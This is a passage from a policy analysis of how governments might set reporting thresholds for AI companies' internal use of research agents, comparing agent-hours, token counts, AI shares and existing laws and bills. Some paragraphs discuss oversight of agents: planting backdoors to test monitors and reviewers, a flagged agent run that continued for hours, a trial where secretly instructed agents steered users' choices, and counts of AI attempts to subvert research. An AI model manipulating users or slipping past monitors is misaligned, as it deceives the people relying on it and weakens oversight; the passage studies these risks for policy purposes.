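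The most detailed count for a single piece of work comes from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project. Its agents generated 130 billion tokens in 880,000 agent-hours, or about 148,000 tokens per agent-hour (41 a second). Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read the text full-time. At 2,000 hours a year, that is eight to ten hours of reading per agent-hour.

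OpenAI had a machine verify the mathematics, but that does not confirm the number of agents or tokens. The project is also unlikely to be typical. METR (2026) notes that reports of AI's contributions to research favour successes and are hard to generalise from. A company would have less reason to announce that it had run 10,000 agents for 88 hours without solving anything.

### Why the units drift

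The counts in a company's logs change as its models change, although they look more solid than shares because the company can read them directly. Suppose a laboratory's agents run for a million hours a month at the Navier–Stokes rate, and its list price is $10 per million tokens, a figure chosen only for this example. The agents accomplish the same research in every row below.

| What changes | Agent-hours | Tokens | Cost at list price |
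|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 148 billion | $1.48 million |
| The model generates tokens twice as fast | 500,000 | 148 billion | $1.48 million |
| The model needs twice as many tokens for each task | 2,000,000 | 296 billion | $2.96 million |
| The developer halves its list price | 1,000,000 | 148 billion | $0.74 million |

A model that runs twice as fast could cut this laboratory's count from a million agent-hours to half a million without reducing the amount of research its agents do. The company might then give the agents more work, which would bring the count back to a million while doubling the research output. Token counts don't change with speed, but they rise when a new model reasons at greater length before it answers. They also depend on whether the company includes input. An agent rereads its instructions, files and earlier steps as it works, so a total that includes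 this input can be many times larger than a count of only the text the agent writes.

Dollars are the weakest unit for a law. OpenAI values its researchers' use at its own list prices rather than at what the computing costs it, and a company that sets its own prices could lower its reported spending by cutting them. Dollars and hours are also already diverging. Between August and October, the median researcher's daily use roughly quadrupled in dollars, while agent-workdays per researcher rose 1.8-fold, or 2.6-fold if the later ratio is per calendar day. An agent-hour therefore seems to have become roughly 1.5 to 2.2 times as expensive, although this estimate compares a median with an average. More expensive models, faster models or longer reasoning could each explain the increase.

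Another problem with counting instances is that their number rises and falls through the day. iXBT reports that by mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. Spread over 24 hours, 5.7 agent-workdays average 1.9 agents per researcher. A company with 1,000 researchers could therefore reach a threshold of 4,000 instances at its peak but fall far below it on average.

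Agent-hours avoid this last difficulty and need no price list, so they are probably the best of these units for a count threshold. A government would still have to revise the threshold as models become faster. It could also ask for token counts, because a jump in tokens per agent-hour would suggest that an agent-hour no longer represents the same amount of work.

### Who checks the figures

Most of these numbers, including the ratio, spending and success rates, are OpenAI's own measurements. For the success rates in its September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was unclear. The company also has a commercial interest in the results. OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, an essay on what businesses can gain from more capable models, uses the 3.1 ratio as an example of what agents do for the company's own researchers.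 That interest is a reason to want someone outside OpenAI to check the ratio, though it doesn't make the ratio wrong.

Anthropic has given outsiders more access. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and earlier METR research had found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys. Some of the same criticisms can be made of OpenAI's polls.

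For its next review, METR had more access, including a private version of the August risk report and extensive internal data from Anthropic. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company and a well-informed reviewer can therefore disagree about whether the company has passed a threshold that depends on judgement. A reporting duty based on a clearly defined number of agent-hours would leave less room for disagreement.

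A reviewer with more access may be able to publish less of the evidence. For its separate assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, METR accepted the company's right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, even by Anthropic's own researchers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

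His second reason has some merit, since METR worries about that kind of acceleration. But it applies mainly to the methods behind the speed-up. A competitor would learn much less from a total of agent-hours, and a company could give that total to a regulator in confidence. METR had also planned to verify how much compute Anthropic devotes to safety, but that check was dropped midway through the assessment, according to Pistillo and colleagues. They conclude that voluntary arrangements are unlikely to be enough in the long run.

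METR's assessment was in any case about the speed of progress. An auditor confirming the figure of 30,000 agents would need to sample the logs, check how the company treats idle sessions and look for platforms missing from the logs. To confirm the 26%, the auditor would also need to re-rate a sample of the work, preferably without Claude.

### Whether these measures have had their day

Pistillo and colleagues argue that three common measures have saturated or soon will: the share of code that AI writes, the total amount of code, and the agent-to-human ratio. They also argue that such measures show how much agents do, which has an uncertain relation to research progress.

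The objection is strongest for shares of code. Anthropic's share of merged code and its figure for work in which AI at least collaborates can each rise by less than ten percentage points, so neither can reflect much further change. Its figure for work that AI leads is 26% and can still rise substantially. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report automation levels of this kind in more detail.

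OpenAI's ratio has not saturated in this sense, since it nearly doubled in about two months. The complaint against it is that it is inflated. If agents can produce thousands of years' worth of reading in under four days, a rising ratio may mean only that agents have become cheaper to run. Both staff polls support this complaint, since they are compatible with an agent-hour replacing much less than an hour of human work.

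Pistillo and colleagues would rather measure how well people still review and direct the agents. They propose that companies plant deliberate flaws, such as a backdoor in the code, and report how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They also propose that companies report how long they take to deal with a problem. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

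These measures are closer to what a government worries about, but they would make poor reporting thresholds. The first requires controlled tests, and Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind on the people who review what the monitors flag. The second is available only after something has gone wrong. Agent-hours, by contrast, accumulate every day, even at companies that have never tested their reviewers.

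Measures of oversight also need to be reported with absolute counts. During a delay of two and a half hours, ten agents can do another 25 agent-hours of work, while 10,000 agents can do another 25,000. Pistillo and colleagues themselves start from a count, the number of transcripts, when they estimate how little agent activity people at Anthropic review. Chan and colleagues similarly recommend using several metrics together because each can make up for weaknesses in the others.

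## Thresholds in current laws, bills and proposals

California, New York and the European Union have rules on companies' internal AI use, but none of them sets a level of use above which a company must report. The numbers in these rules are almost all absolute, and they measure other things, mainly the compute used to train a model and the company's revenue. Several bills in the US Congress would give the government more information about internal use, but they don't set a level either.

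### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, which MultiState (2025) describes as those with revenue above $500 million. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take almost 8,000 years to reach 10^26, so a developer with 10,000 such chips would need about 290 days.

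Training compute is a count, but it does not measure how much a company uses the model after training. The figure is the same whether a developer runs one copy of the model or 30,000.

The duty to report accidents depends only on the compute test. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The duties on internal use apply only to large developers, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments. The harm is defined in absolute terms, as an incident that injures 50 or more people or does $1 billion of damage, according to MultiState.

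A company could report in its summary that the risk is low without stating how many agents it runs or how much of its research they do. If it doubled its agent-hours between two summaries, the state might never find out.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has substantially the same text, according to Delaney and colleagues. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

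Delaney and colleagues also point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for a company's framework, although the company must follow what it writes. Any thresholds for research automation that a company includes in its framework could therefore gain some legal force. Chan and colleagues describe two such thresholds. Anthropic's refers to AI compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. OpenAI's refers to a model that has the same effect as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

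OpenAI's threshold is close to a proportional one. If the assistant gets as much done as a researcher, then qA equals H, and AI does half of the work regardless of the company's size. But the threshold concerns the effect a model can have, so OpenAI could judge that a model has crossed it before many researchers use the model.

### What "extensively" could mean

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a company to describe how it reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a frontier model or "use it extensively internally". "Extensively" is the nearest thing to a usage threshold in either law, and neither law defines it. It could refer to a share, such as the part of the company's agent work that runs on the new model, or to a count, such as the model's agent-hours.

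| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 500 | 10,000 |
| Agent-hours a month on all models | 160,000 | 8,000,000 |
| Part of those hours on the new model | 90% | 5% |
| Agent-hours a month on the new model | 144,000 | 400,000 |

If "extensively" means for more than half of a company's agent work, only company A uses the new model extensively. If it means for more than 250,000 agent-hours a month, only company B does.

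The rest of the sentence suggests the legislature may have meant neither an absolute nor a proportional threshold. Extensive internal use appears alongside the release of a model, as something a company decides to do. A company decides to move a model from testing into everyday work, but it seldom decides to pass a percentage. On this reading, the review is due when staff start to rely on the model, even if only a few do. In the six weeks before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a share or count threshold might have required a review at any point or not at all, depending on how quickly staff adopted the model.

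This seems the most natural reading, but companies may not all adopt it. Each company writes its own framework, so one could define "extensively" as a share and another as a count. The practical effect would be limited, since extensive use calls for an internal review and does not by itself require a report to the state.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act also uses a training-compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Act has no revenue test for these models. Delaney and colleagues note that it does not specify whether its duties apply to internal use.

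The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, is clearer. Its definition of "use" includes use by the developer itself, and it lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. Signatories must also describe to the European AI Office how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

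This requirement is more direct than anything in SB 53, but a company can meet it with a description that contains no numbers. It could write that its engineers use the model to write and check training code, whether it had 50 agents or 50,000.

### Bills in Congress

Most of the federal bills base their requirements on events or on what a model can do. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte and five cosponsors introduced in July 2026, would require companies to have safety frameworks and would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, unveiled the same day, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models. It would also require them to report incidents, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). An incident report reaches the government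 after something has gone wrong, regardless of how many agents the company was running.

The capability trigger in the AI Incident Reporting Act could produce an earlier warning. The strictest bill, Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also depends on capability. It would prohibit systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, so a company with such a system would break the law even if it ran only one instance.

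The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), which Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced in August, deals most directly with how much companies use AI in research. Whitesides's office says in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that one reason for the bill is that the public does not always see the largest laboratories' most advanced systems.

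The bill works through the agreements under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests models before release. NIST could sign such an agreement only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, the "extent" to which AI helped to develop the model. The bill gives three examples of what NIST could ask for:

- a metric that the developer already keeps in the ordinary course of business
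- an estimate of how far the developer used AI without human review
- the method behind that estimate

"Extent" has the same ambiguity as "extensively". If NIST asked for metrics that companies already keep, Anthropic could report its 30,000 agents or its figure of 26% for AI-led work, and OpenAI could report its ratio of 5.7. NIST would learn more about each company, but it could not rank the two without asking further questions. The estimate of unreviewed use would probably be a share, and it is more directly relevant to oversight than most figures that companies publish.

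The duty would apply only to companies that signed a testing agreement, so it could discourage some from signing. And because each disclosure would cover the development of one model, a company could increase its use of agents for months without disclosing it until it submitted the next model for testing.

Anthropic's draft bill would cover companies with $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Both thresholds are absolute. The spending threshold would cover some companies that the revenue threshold misses, but it does not measure how much of the research AI does.

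Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Congress could also weaken the state laws. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reports on a discussion draft from Obernolte that would limit what states can regulate. Such a law could displace the internal-use duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, depending on its exemptions.

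### California's recommendations of November 2026

California may be the first to require developers to report both an absolute amount and a share of internal AI use. On 18 November, Governor Newsom released recommendations that he had ordered in September, after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents. One would make developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Pistillo and colleagues add that the state's Government Operations Agency recommended mandatory reporting of automation levels similar to Anthropic's, which are expressed as shares of the company's AI research. As reported, neither recommendation sets a level of use that triggers disclosure.

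The compute figure would need a careful definition. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per active parameter (a number in the model that it uses to produce a given piece of text) for each token it generates. If a model with 200 billion active parameters ran for a million agent-hours in a month, at the rate of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project, it would generate about 148 billion tokens, which would take about 6 × 10^22 operations. That is roughly 1/1,700 of SB 53's training threshold of 10^26 operations, so a legislature could not simply reuse that threshold as a monthly limit for agents. The total would be much higher if it included the text that agents read, and higher still if it included the experiments they launch.

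The recommendations also cover recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, while a policy director quoted in Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) calls it a ban. "Without human input" amounts to a threshold of 100% AI involvement, so a ban that used this definition would not cover a company in which people still made one decision in a thousand. A cap below 100% would require a way to measure the human contribution.

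Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January.

| Text | Status | What prompts information on internal use | Share or count of internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | SB 53 in force; RAISE from 1 January 2027 | A regular schedule, or an incident | Neither |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; published July 2025 | A report on each model | Neither |
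| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill, June 2026 | A model able to speed up or automate AI research | Neither |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, July 2026 | The company's safety framework | Neither |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill, July 2026 | An incident | Neither |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Bill, August 2026 | A request from NIST under a testing agreement | Either |
| California's recommendations | Published November 2026 | A duty to disclose | Both |

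### What researchers propose

Researchers have suggested more detailed measures than lawmakers have. Of the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose, these seven are shares, counts or records of actual AI use:

| Metric | Type | Among their candidates for confidential reporting to governments |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used for each activity | Count, from which shares follow | Yes |
| Compute as a part of research spending | Share | Yes |
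| Incidents in which AI tried to subvert research | Count | Yes |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Neither; a survey | Yes |
| Researchers' time spent on each activity | Share | No |
| AI-generated work with defects | Share | No |
| Number of researchers | Count | No |

The other seven are mainly tests of models and of oversight, along with a staff survey and a list of what AI systems may do without approval.

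None of the 14 counts agents or the hours they run. The closest is the compute a company uses for internal inference, which would give a government a fair idea of scale. But the four candidates for confidential reporting leave out the number of researchers, so a government could not calculate the amount of agent work per researcher. Companies could easily add that number, because their personnel departments already record it.

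Delaney and colleagues propose that a company write a risk report whenever it begins to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. This test compares a company's models with one another, so it works equally well for a laboratory of 50 people and one of 5,000. It would also apply to a dangerous model from its first day of use, when hardly anyone was using it.

The test is less sensitive to scale. A company that ran ten times as many agents on the same model would not have to file a new report, although its regular summaries would continue. A series of small updates might not trigger a report either. A model that improved by 3% a week might never be "substantially" better than the week before, yet after a year it would be more than four times as good. Comparing each model with the last one the company reported on would avoid this. The reports would still contain some information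 on scale, because Delaney and colleagues want them to include measures of AI's contribution to real research and the number of people with each level of access.

Pistillo and colleagues want a federal standard focused on review and decision-making, which they expect to still be changing in 2027 and 2028. A task force set up by the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence would write the standard. Besides the measures of review that they suggest, each company would list the decisions it reserves for people, such as starting a large training run or weakening the monitoring of agents, and report any case in which an agent made one of those decisions.

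Human approval may mean little if people accept whatever an agent recommends. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which agents were secretly instructed to favour one option, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. They therefore suggest that companies plant flawed proposals and report the share that people reject.

A regulator with all this information would know much more about human control, but most of it would not reflect the scale of AI use. Two companies could give identical answers even if one ran a hundred times as many agents. The main exception is a proposal that companies report how much compute agents can allocate to experiments without approval. The regulator could tell from a figure in GPU-hours how large an unapproved experiment could become, but if the company reported a percentage of its research compute, the regulator would also need the total.

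IFP suggests that governments specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company passed that level, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff towards safety research or making existing AI more widely available. IFP argues that people who disagree about the future may still be able to agree on such a rule. Someone who expects automation to stall gives up little by accepting a threshold they think no company will reach.

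### Why lawmakers chose absolute tests

The stated purpose of SB 53's thresholds was to regulate the largest companies. A committee analysis (California Assembly, 2025) describes the bill as a "light-touch approach" for "the largest developers of the most powerful models". A proportional threshold would not have served that purpose, because a start-up can pass 80% as easily as a large laboratory.

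Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, warning that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. In the part of his veto message that the California Assembly reproduces, he called for a solution "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened the working group that wrote the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025. In *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*, its article on the report, the law firm Fisher Phillips expected lawmakers to tie disclosure to compute, model size or the scale of deployment. All three are absolute thresholds, so the objection to looking only at large models did not lead to a proportional test.

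Lawmakers probably had practical reasons too. A company knows its revenue from its accounts and can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, so it can tell in advance whether the law will apply. An AI share is much harder to establish in advance. The order of events may also matter, because lawmakers adopted training compute as a rough guide to how dangerous a model might be when the main worry was what customers could do with it. SB 53 then attached its internal-use duties to the same test. Its use of that test is therefore weak evidence that lawmakers compared shares and counts of internal use and preferred counts.

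### Whether disclosure should be mandatory

Pistillo and colleagues argue that companies are taking risks whose consequences may fall on the public. They add that governments cannot use emergency powers well without knowing how a company runs its research. For example, an order to contain a dangerous model may fail if agents are already running whole lines of research and the threat spreads without any employee noticing. Mandatory disclosure could also lead to better policy. IFP warns that if serious risks appear while governments are unprepared, political pressure could produce crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

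One objection to reporting is that it could expose commercial secrets. Chan and colleagues rate figures on compute use as highly sensitive because competitors could use them to infer a company's resources and research productivity. Delaney and colleagues also warn that a public account of safeguards against malicious insiders could help those insiders. Both groups suggest confidential reporting for sensitive material, which answers most of this objection if the government can keep the information secure.

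Confidentiality does less to reduce companies' incentive to report low numbers. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate their automation if they fear that the government will intervene. Companies would be more tempted to understate a figure that triggers burdensome duties than one that the government only collects.

IFP asks companies and industry bodies to publish information about trends in research automation voluntarily, and asks Congress to legislate on risk management, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and specifications for how models should behave. Its criteria for near-term policy include imposing little burden or bringing clear benefits, not putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage, and not creating a regulatory apparatus that officials are likely to misuse. These criteria could support keeping publication of the trend data voluntary. The criterion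 about cautious companies can also support a mandate, because a company that voluntarily publishes candid figures takes on a burden that its less open competitors avoid.

The objections are strongest against public disclosure and against penalties tied to a disputed measure. They are weaker against a confidential report of a few totals that a company already records, such as its compute and number of researchers. Someone would still have to check those totals. California has begun to prepare for outside checks with SB 813, a 2026 law on independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. However, both laws concern assessments of AI systems and models, which differ from audits of a company's agent-hour logs.

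## Small laboratories and large diversified companies

The two trial thresholds give the most different results for very small and very large companies, as three hypothetical companies illustrate. The first is a near-frontier laboratory, which trains its own models and has nearly matched the best ones. The second is a start-up that writes business software using other companies' models. The third is a diversified company that has an AI division and much larger businesses, such as phones or advertising. As before, q is 1 and each person works 160 hours a month.

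| Company | Staff | Agent-hours per human hour | Agent-hours a month | AI share | Must report at 80%? | Must report at 1,000,000 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-frontier laboratory | 60 | 30 | 288,000 | 97% | Yes | No |
| Software start-up | 5 | 20 | 16,000 | 95% | Yes | No |
| Diversified company | 20,000 technical | 1 | 3,200,000 | 50% | No | Yes |

The share threshold also barely distinguishes the laboratory from the start-up. The laboratory uses 18 times as many agent-hours, but their shares differ by only two percentage points, which could be measurement error.

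A ratio of 30 is far above the 5.7 that OpenAI reports, but a well-funded laboratory could pay for it. Anthropic's nine-agent demonstration cost $22 per agent-hour. At that rate, a ratio of 30 would cost about $5,300 per person per working day, which is more than OpenAI's median researcher used in October but far less than its 90th-percentile researcher used. The start-up would spend $352,000 a month at the same rate. Few five-person firms could afford that, so its agents would have to do cheaper work, such as editing text. Spending on compute would therefore distinguish the two companies much better than the AI share does.

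### What real small laboratories can afford

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues founded in June 2024, is close in size to the model laboratory. It has more than 50 employees and has raised $7 billion, about $5 billion of it from the chip maker Nvidia, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). It had released no notable model or research paper by late July, when it was valued at $32 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026). *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects the Nvidia deal to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months.

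Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, is somewhat larger. TBPN Digest's *Nvidia invests in Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), a news digest item, put its staff at 120 in March, though the number may be out of date. The company raised $2 billion in July 2025. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, reported that in September 2026 it was in talks to raise another $5–6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia. That report is based on what an investor told its own backers, so the terms could change.

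The table shows what the trial thresholds would mean for companies of these sizes if every employee did research and the agent-to-human ratio matched OpenAI's.

| | SSI | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 50 | 120 |
| Human hours a month | 8,000 | 19,200 |
| Agent-hours a month at a ratio of 5.7 | 45,600 | 109,000 |
| AI share at that ratio | 85% | 85% |
| Ratio needed to reach 1,000,000 agent-hours | 125 | 52 |

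Both would have to report under the share threshold but would be far below the count threshold. A lack of money would not keep them below it. At $22 per agent-hour, the $7 billion that SSI has raised would pay for a million agent-hours a month for 26 years.

A limited supply of chips might not keep small laboratories below the count threshold for long either. NVIDIA says that Thinking Machines will deploy at least one gigawatt of its Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027. That is roughly enough power for 750,000 homes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026). If each chip takes four kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a gigawatt powers 250,000 chips. If a tenth of these chips ran one agent each, the company would have 25,000 agents and about 18 million agent-hours a month. With 120 staff, that is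 about 950 agent-hours for every human hour. Thinking Machines may well use its chips differently, since it also trains models and serves customers, but its small staff would not keep it below the count threshold.

### Whether small laboratories should have to report

A small laboratory has few people to check what its agents do. If staff spend a tenth of their time on checking, the model laboratory has 12 seconds of staff time for each agent-hour, while the diversified company has six minutes. Chan and colleagues also worry that if automation leaves far fewer researchers, a handful of people could decide whether to develop and use dangerous capabilities, with little to restrain them inside or outside the company.

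Staff departures also matter more in a small company. Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026) reports that Meta has hired five founding members of Thinking Machines. SSI also lost its chief executive to Meta. If six people at the model laboratory understand its monitoring system and two of them leave, it loses a third of its ability to supervise its agents.

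However, a small laboratory has fewer agents to supervise. The model laboratory has about 400 working at any moment, compared with about 4,400 at the diversified company. Sixty people may also know more about each other's work than 20,000 do. Large companies can have weak checks too. Murati was reflecting on her time at OpenAI when she said that governance "should not hinge on one person". A high share is therefore a reason to ask how a company supervises its agents, but it is a poor measure of how well the company supervises them.

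Another reason to include small laboratories is that they might reach the frontier without outsiders noticing. IFP warns that research automation could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those available to the public, which could give the company economic power or an advantage in cyber operations. If a laboratory has no product, outsiders have no model to test. Nvidia said it invested in SSI after gaining rare access to its research, which it thought showed real progress. A government has no comparable access, and Nvidia's judgement is hardly independent because it sells SSI its chips.

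The main argument against including small laboratories is that most have too little compute to advance the frontier. For example, Thinking Machines' latest model, Inkling 2 Small, has 594 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active at a time, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text. If the company used 40 trillion tokens, which would be a large training set, the main stage of training took about 4 × 10^24 operations. That is a twenty-fifth of SB 53's threshold, although reinforcement learning would add to the total. Unless Thinking Machines has trained a much larger model, SB 53 may not apply to it.

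But a laboratory's compute can grow quickly. SSI, for example, plans a tenfold increase. A gigawatt site with 250,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days. A government that waited for a laboratory to pass that threshold could have very little notice. A share threshold would give earlier warning, but it would also flag hundreds of laboratories that never get the chips. Large chip contracts would be a more specific sign, and companies often announce them months ahead.

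Reporting would also take up a larger share of staff time at small firms. If a monthly report takes 16 hours to prepare, whatever the size of the company, that is 2% of the start-up's human hours, 0.2% of the laboratory's and 0.0005% of the diversified company's. Much of the work would be setting up a query of the agent logs, so later reports should take less time. Quarterly reports would also reduce the start-up's share to about 0.7%.

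A more serious problem is that a proportional threshold would require many harmless firms to report. Suppose 10,000 software companies exceed an 80% threshold and ten of them train advanced models. If officials spent an hour on each monthly report, they would need more than 60 full-time staff, and 999 out of every 1,000 reports would be irrelevant.

A narrow definition of AI research, such as Chan and colleagues', could exclude most of these firms. The start-up only builds products on existing models, so it would have no AI research from which to calculate a share. Start-ups that adapt models by doing some of their own training would be harder to classify, and a government might want to set a minimum size for them.

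Count thresholds have the same difficulty with large firms. A bank with 20,000 programmers and a ratio of 1 would run as many agent-hours as the diversified company, without training any models. Such banks are far rarer than software start-ups, but if the government is concerned about acceleration, it would still need to count only agent-hours spent on AI research.

There is a good case for asking a laboratory like SSI to report, but a weak one for asking the start-up. Their chips, spending and kind of work would distinguish the two well, but their AI share and number of staff do not.

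### What a revenue test does to a laboratory with no product

SB 53's internal-use duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. SSI's founders set it up to work without the distraction of revenue targets and commercial products. It had no revenue in February 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and still had no product in July 2026. Such a laboratory would have none of these duties, however many agents it ran, but it would still have to report critical safety incidents once it passed the compute threshold.

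The same laboratory would be treated differently if a larger company owned it, because SB 53 adds together the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, meaning companies under common control. If the diversified company bought the model laboratory after it had passed the compute test, the laboratory would gain the internal-use duties because of its parent's sales of phones and advertising, even if its staff, chips and agents had not changed. A minority investor would not normally have this effect. Nvidia, for example, would own about 6% of Thinking Machines if it invested $3 billion on the reported terms.

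A test based on spending avoids part of this problem. The framework behind Anthropic's draft bill covers a developer of very large models once its AI research costs more than $1 billion a year, even if the developer earns nothing, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If the model laboratory's 60 staff cost $1 million each, it would need to spend another $940 million to reach that threshold, enough to rent about 36,000 chips all year at $3 an hour each.

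SSI may not have passed this line before 2026. Based on figures from Globes, it had raised only about $2 billion from investors other than Nvidia, enough to spend at most about $1 billion a year in its first two years. With Nvidia's money, it could quickly start spending more.

The law would also have to specify when spending on chips counts. Suppose the model laboratory buys $3 billion of chips and uses them for five years. If the whole price counts in the year of purchase, the laboratory's spending passes the $1 billion threshold that year and then falls back to $60 million a year, even though it is still using the chips. If the price is spread evenly over five years, the laboratory spends $660 million a year and never passes the threshold. A test based on the amount of compute that a company owns or rents would produce the same result in all five years.

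### Which part of a diversified company to measure

Whether a law measures the whole company or only its research matters little for a small laboratory, but it can reverse the result for a diversified company. Suppose the model company has 80,000 employees besides its 20,000 technical staff, and the technical staff include an AI division of 3,000, of whom 600 do AI research. Each row below includes the rows under it.

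| What the total covers | Staff | Human hours a month | Agent-hours a month | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 100,000 | 16,000,000 | 4,480,000 | 22% |
| Technical staff | 20,000 | 3,200,000 | 3,200,000 | 50% |
| AI division | 3,000 | 480,000 | 1,440,000 | 75% |
| AI research only | 600 | 96,000 | 864,000 | 90% |

The company exceeds the 80% threshold only if the total is limited to AI research, and it exceeds the count threshold with any other total. A lobbyist trying to spare the company from reporting would therefore want either a percentage threshold based on all of the company's work or a count threshold based on AI research alone.

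The right total depends on what the government wants to know. A share of the whole company's work is almost useless for tracking research automation, because AI could do all the research without changing the figure much. If the 600 researchers all left and agents took over their work, the share for the whole company would stay at 22%. A government concerned about acceleration should use a total that covers AI research, while one concerned about the AI workforce should count agents across the company.

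Published figures already differ in how much of a company they cover. Google's share of code is for the whole company, while OpenAI's ratio is for its research organisation only. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, could have a much higher share than Google as a whole.

Some work also belongs to several units at once. A diversified company's engineers may maintain data-centre software that both trains models and ranks advertisements. Suppose agents spend 400,000 hours a month on such software, on top of the 864,000 hours already counted as AI research. The company would have to report if it assigned half of those shared hours to AI research, for a total of 1,064,000, but not if it assigned a third, for a total of about 997,000. Either split could be defensible, so the law would need a rule for shared work, such as dividing it in proportion to the chips each business uses.

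### Padding the total

A company can lower its AI share without using less AI by adding human work to the total. The 600 researchers in the example work 96,000 hours alongside 864,000 agent-hours. To bring the share down to 80%, the company needs a total of 216,000 human hours. It could reach that total by reclassifying as AI researchers 750 employees who use no agents, such as people who manage data centres or label data by hand.

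If the added employees use agents too, the company needs to add more of them. At 1.5 agent-hours per human hour, the average for the rest of the AI division, it would have to add 1,200 people to bring the share to exactly 80%. The count would then rise to 1,152,000 agent-hours, so adding employees to lower the share could take the company past the count threshold.

The independent laboratory can't do this as cheaply. It has only 60 staff, so it would have to hire 390 more people to bring its 97% share down to 80%. At $200,000 each, that would cost $78 million a year. The companies with the most employees can therefore avoid a share threshold most easily, which is the opposite of what most governments would want.

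A share of compute has the same weakness. If a company uses 50,000 of its 60,000 research chips to run agents, the share is 83%. If it also counts the 140,000 chips that serve search results and advertisements, the share is 25%.

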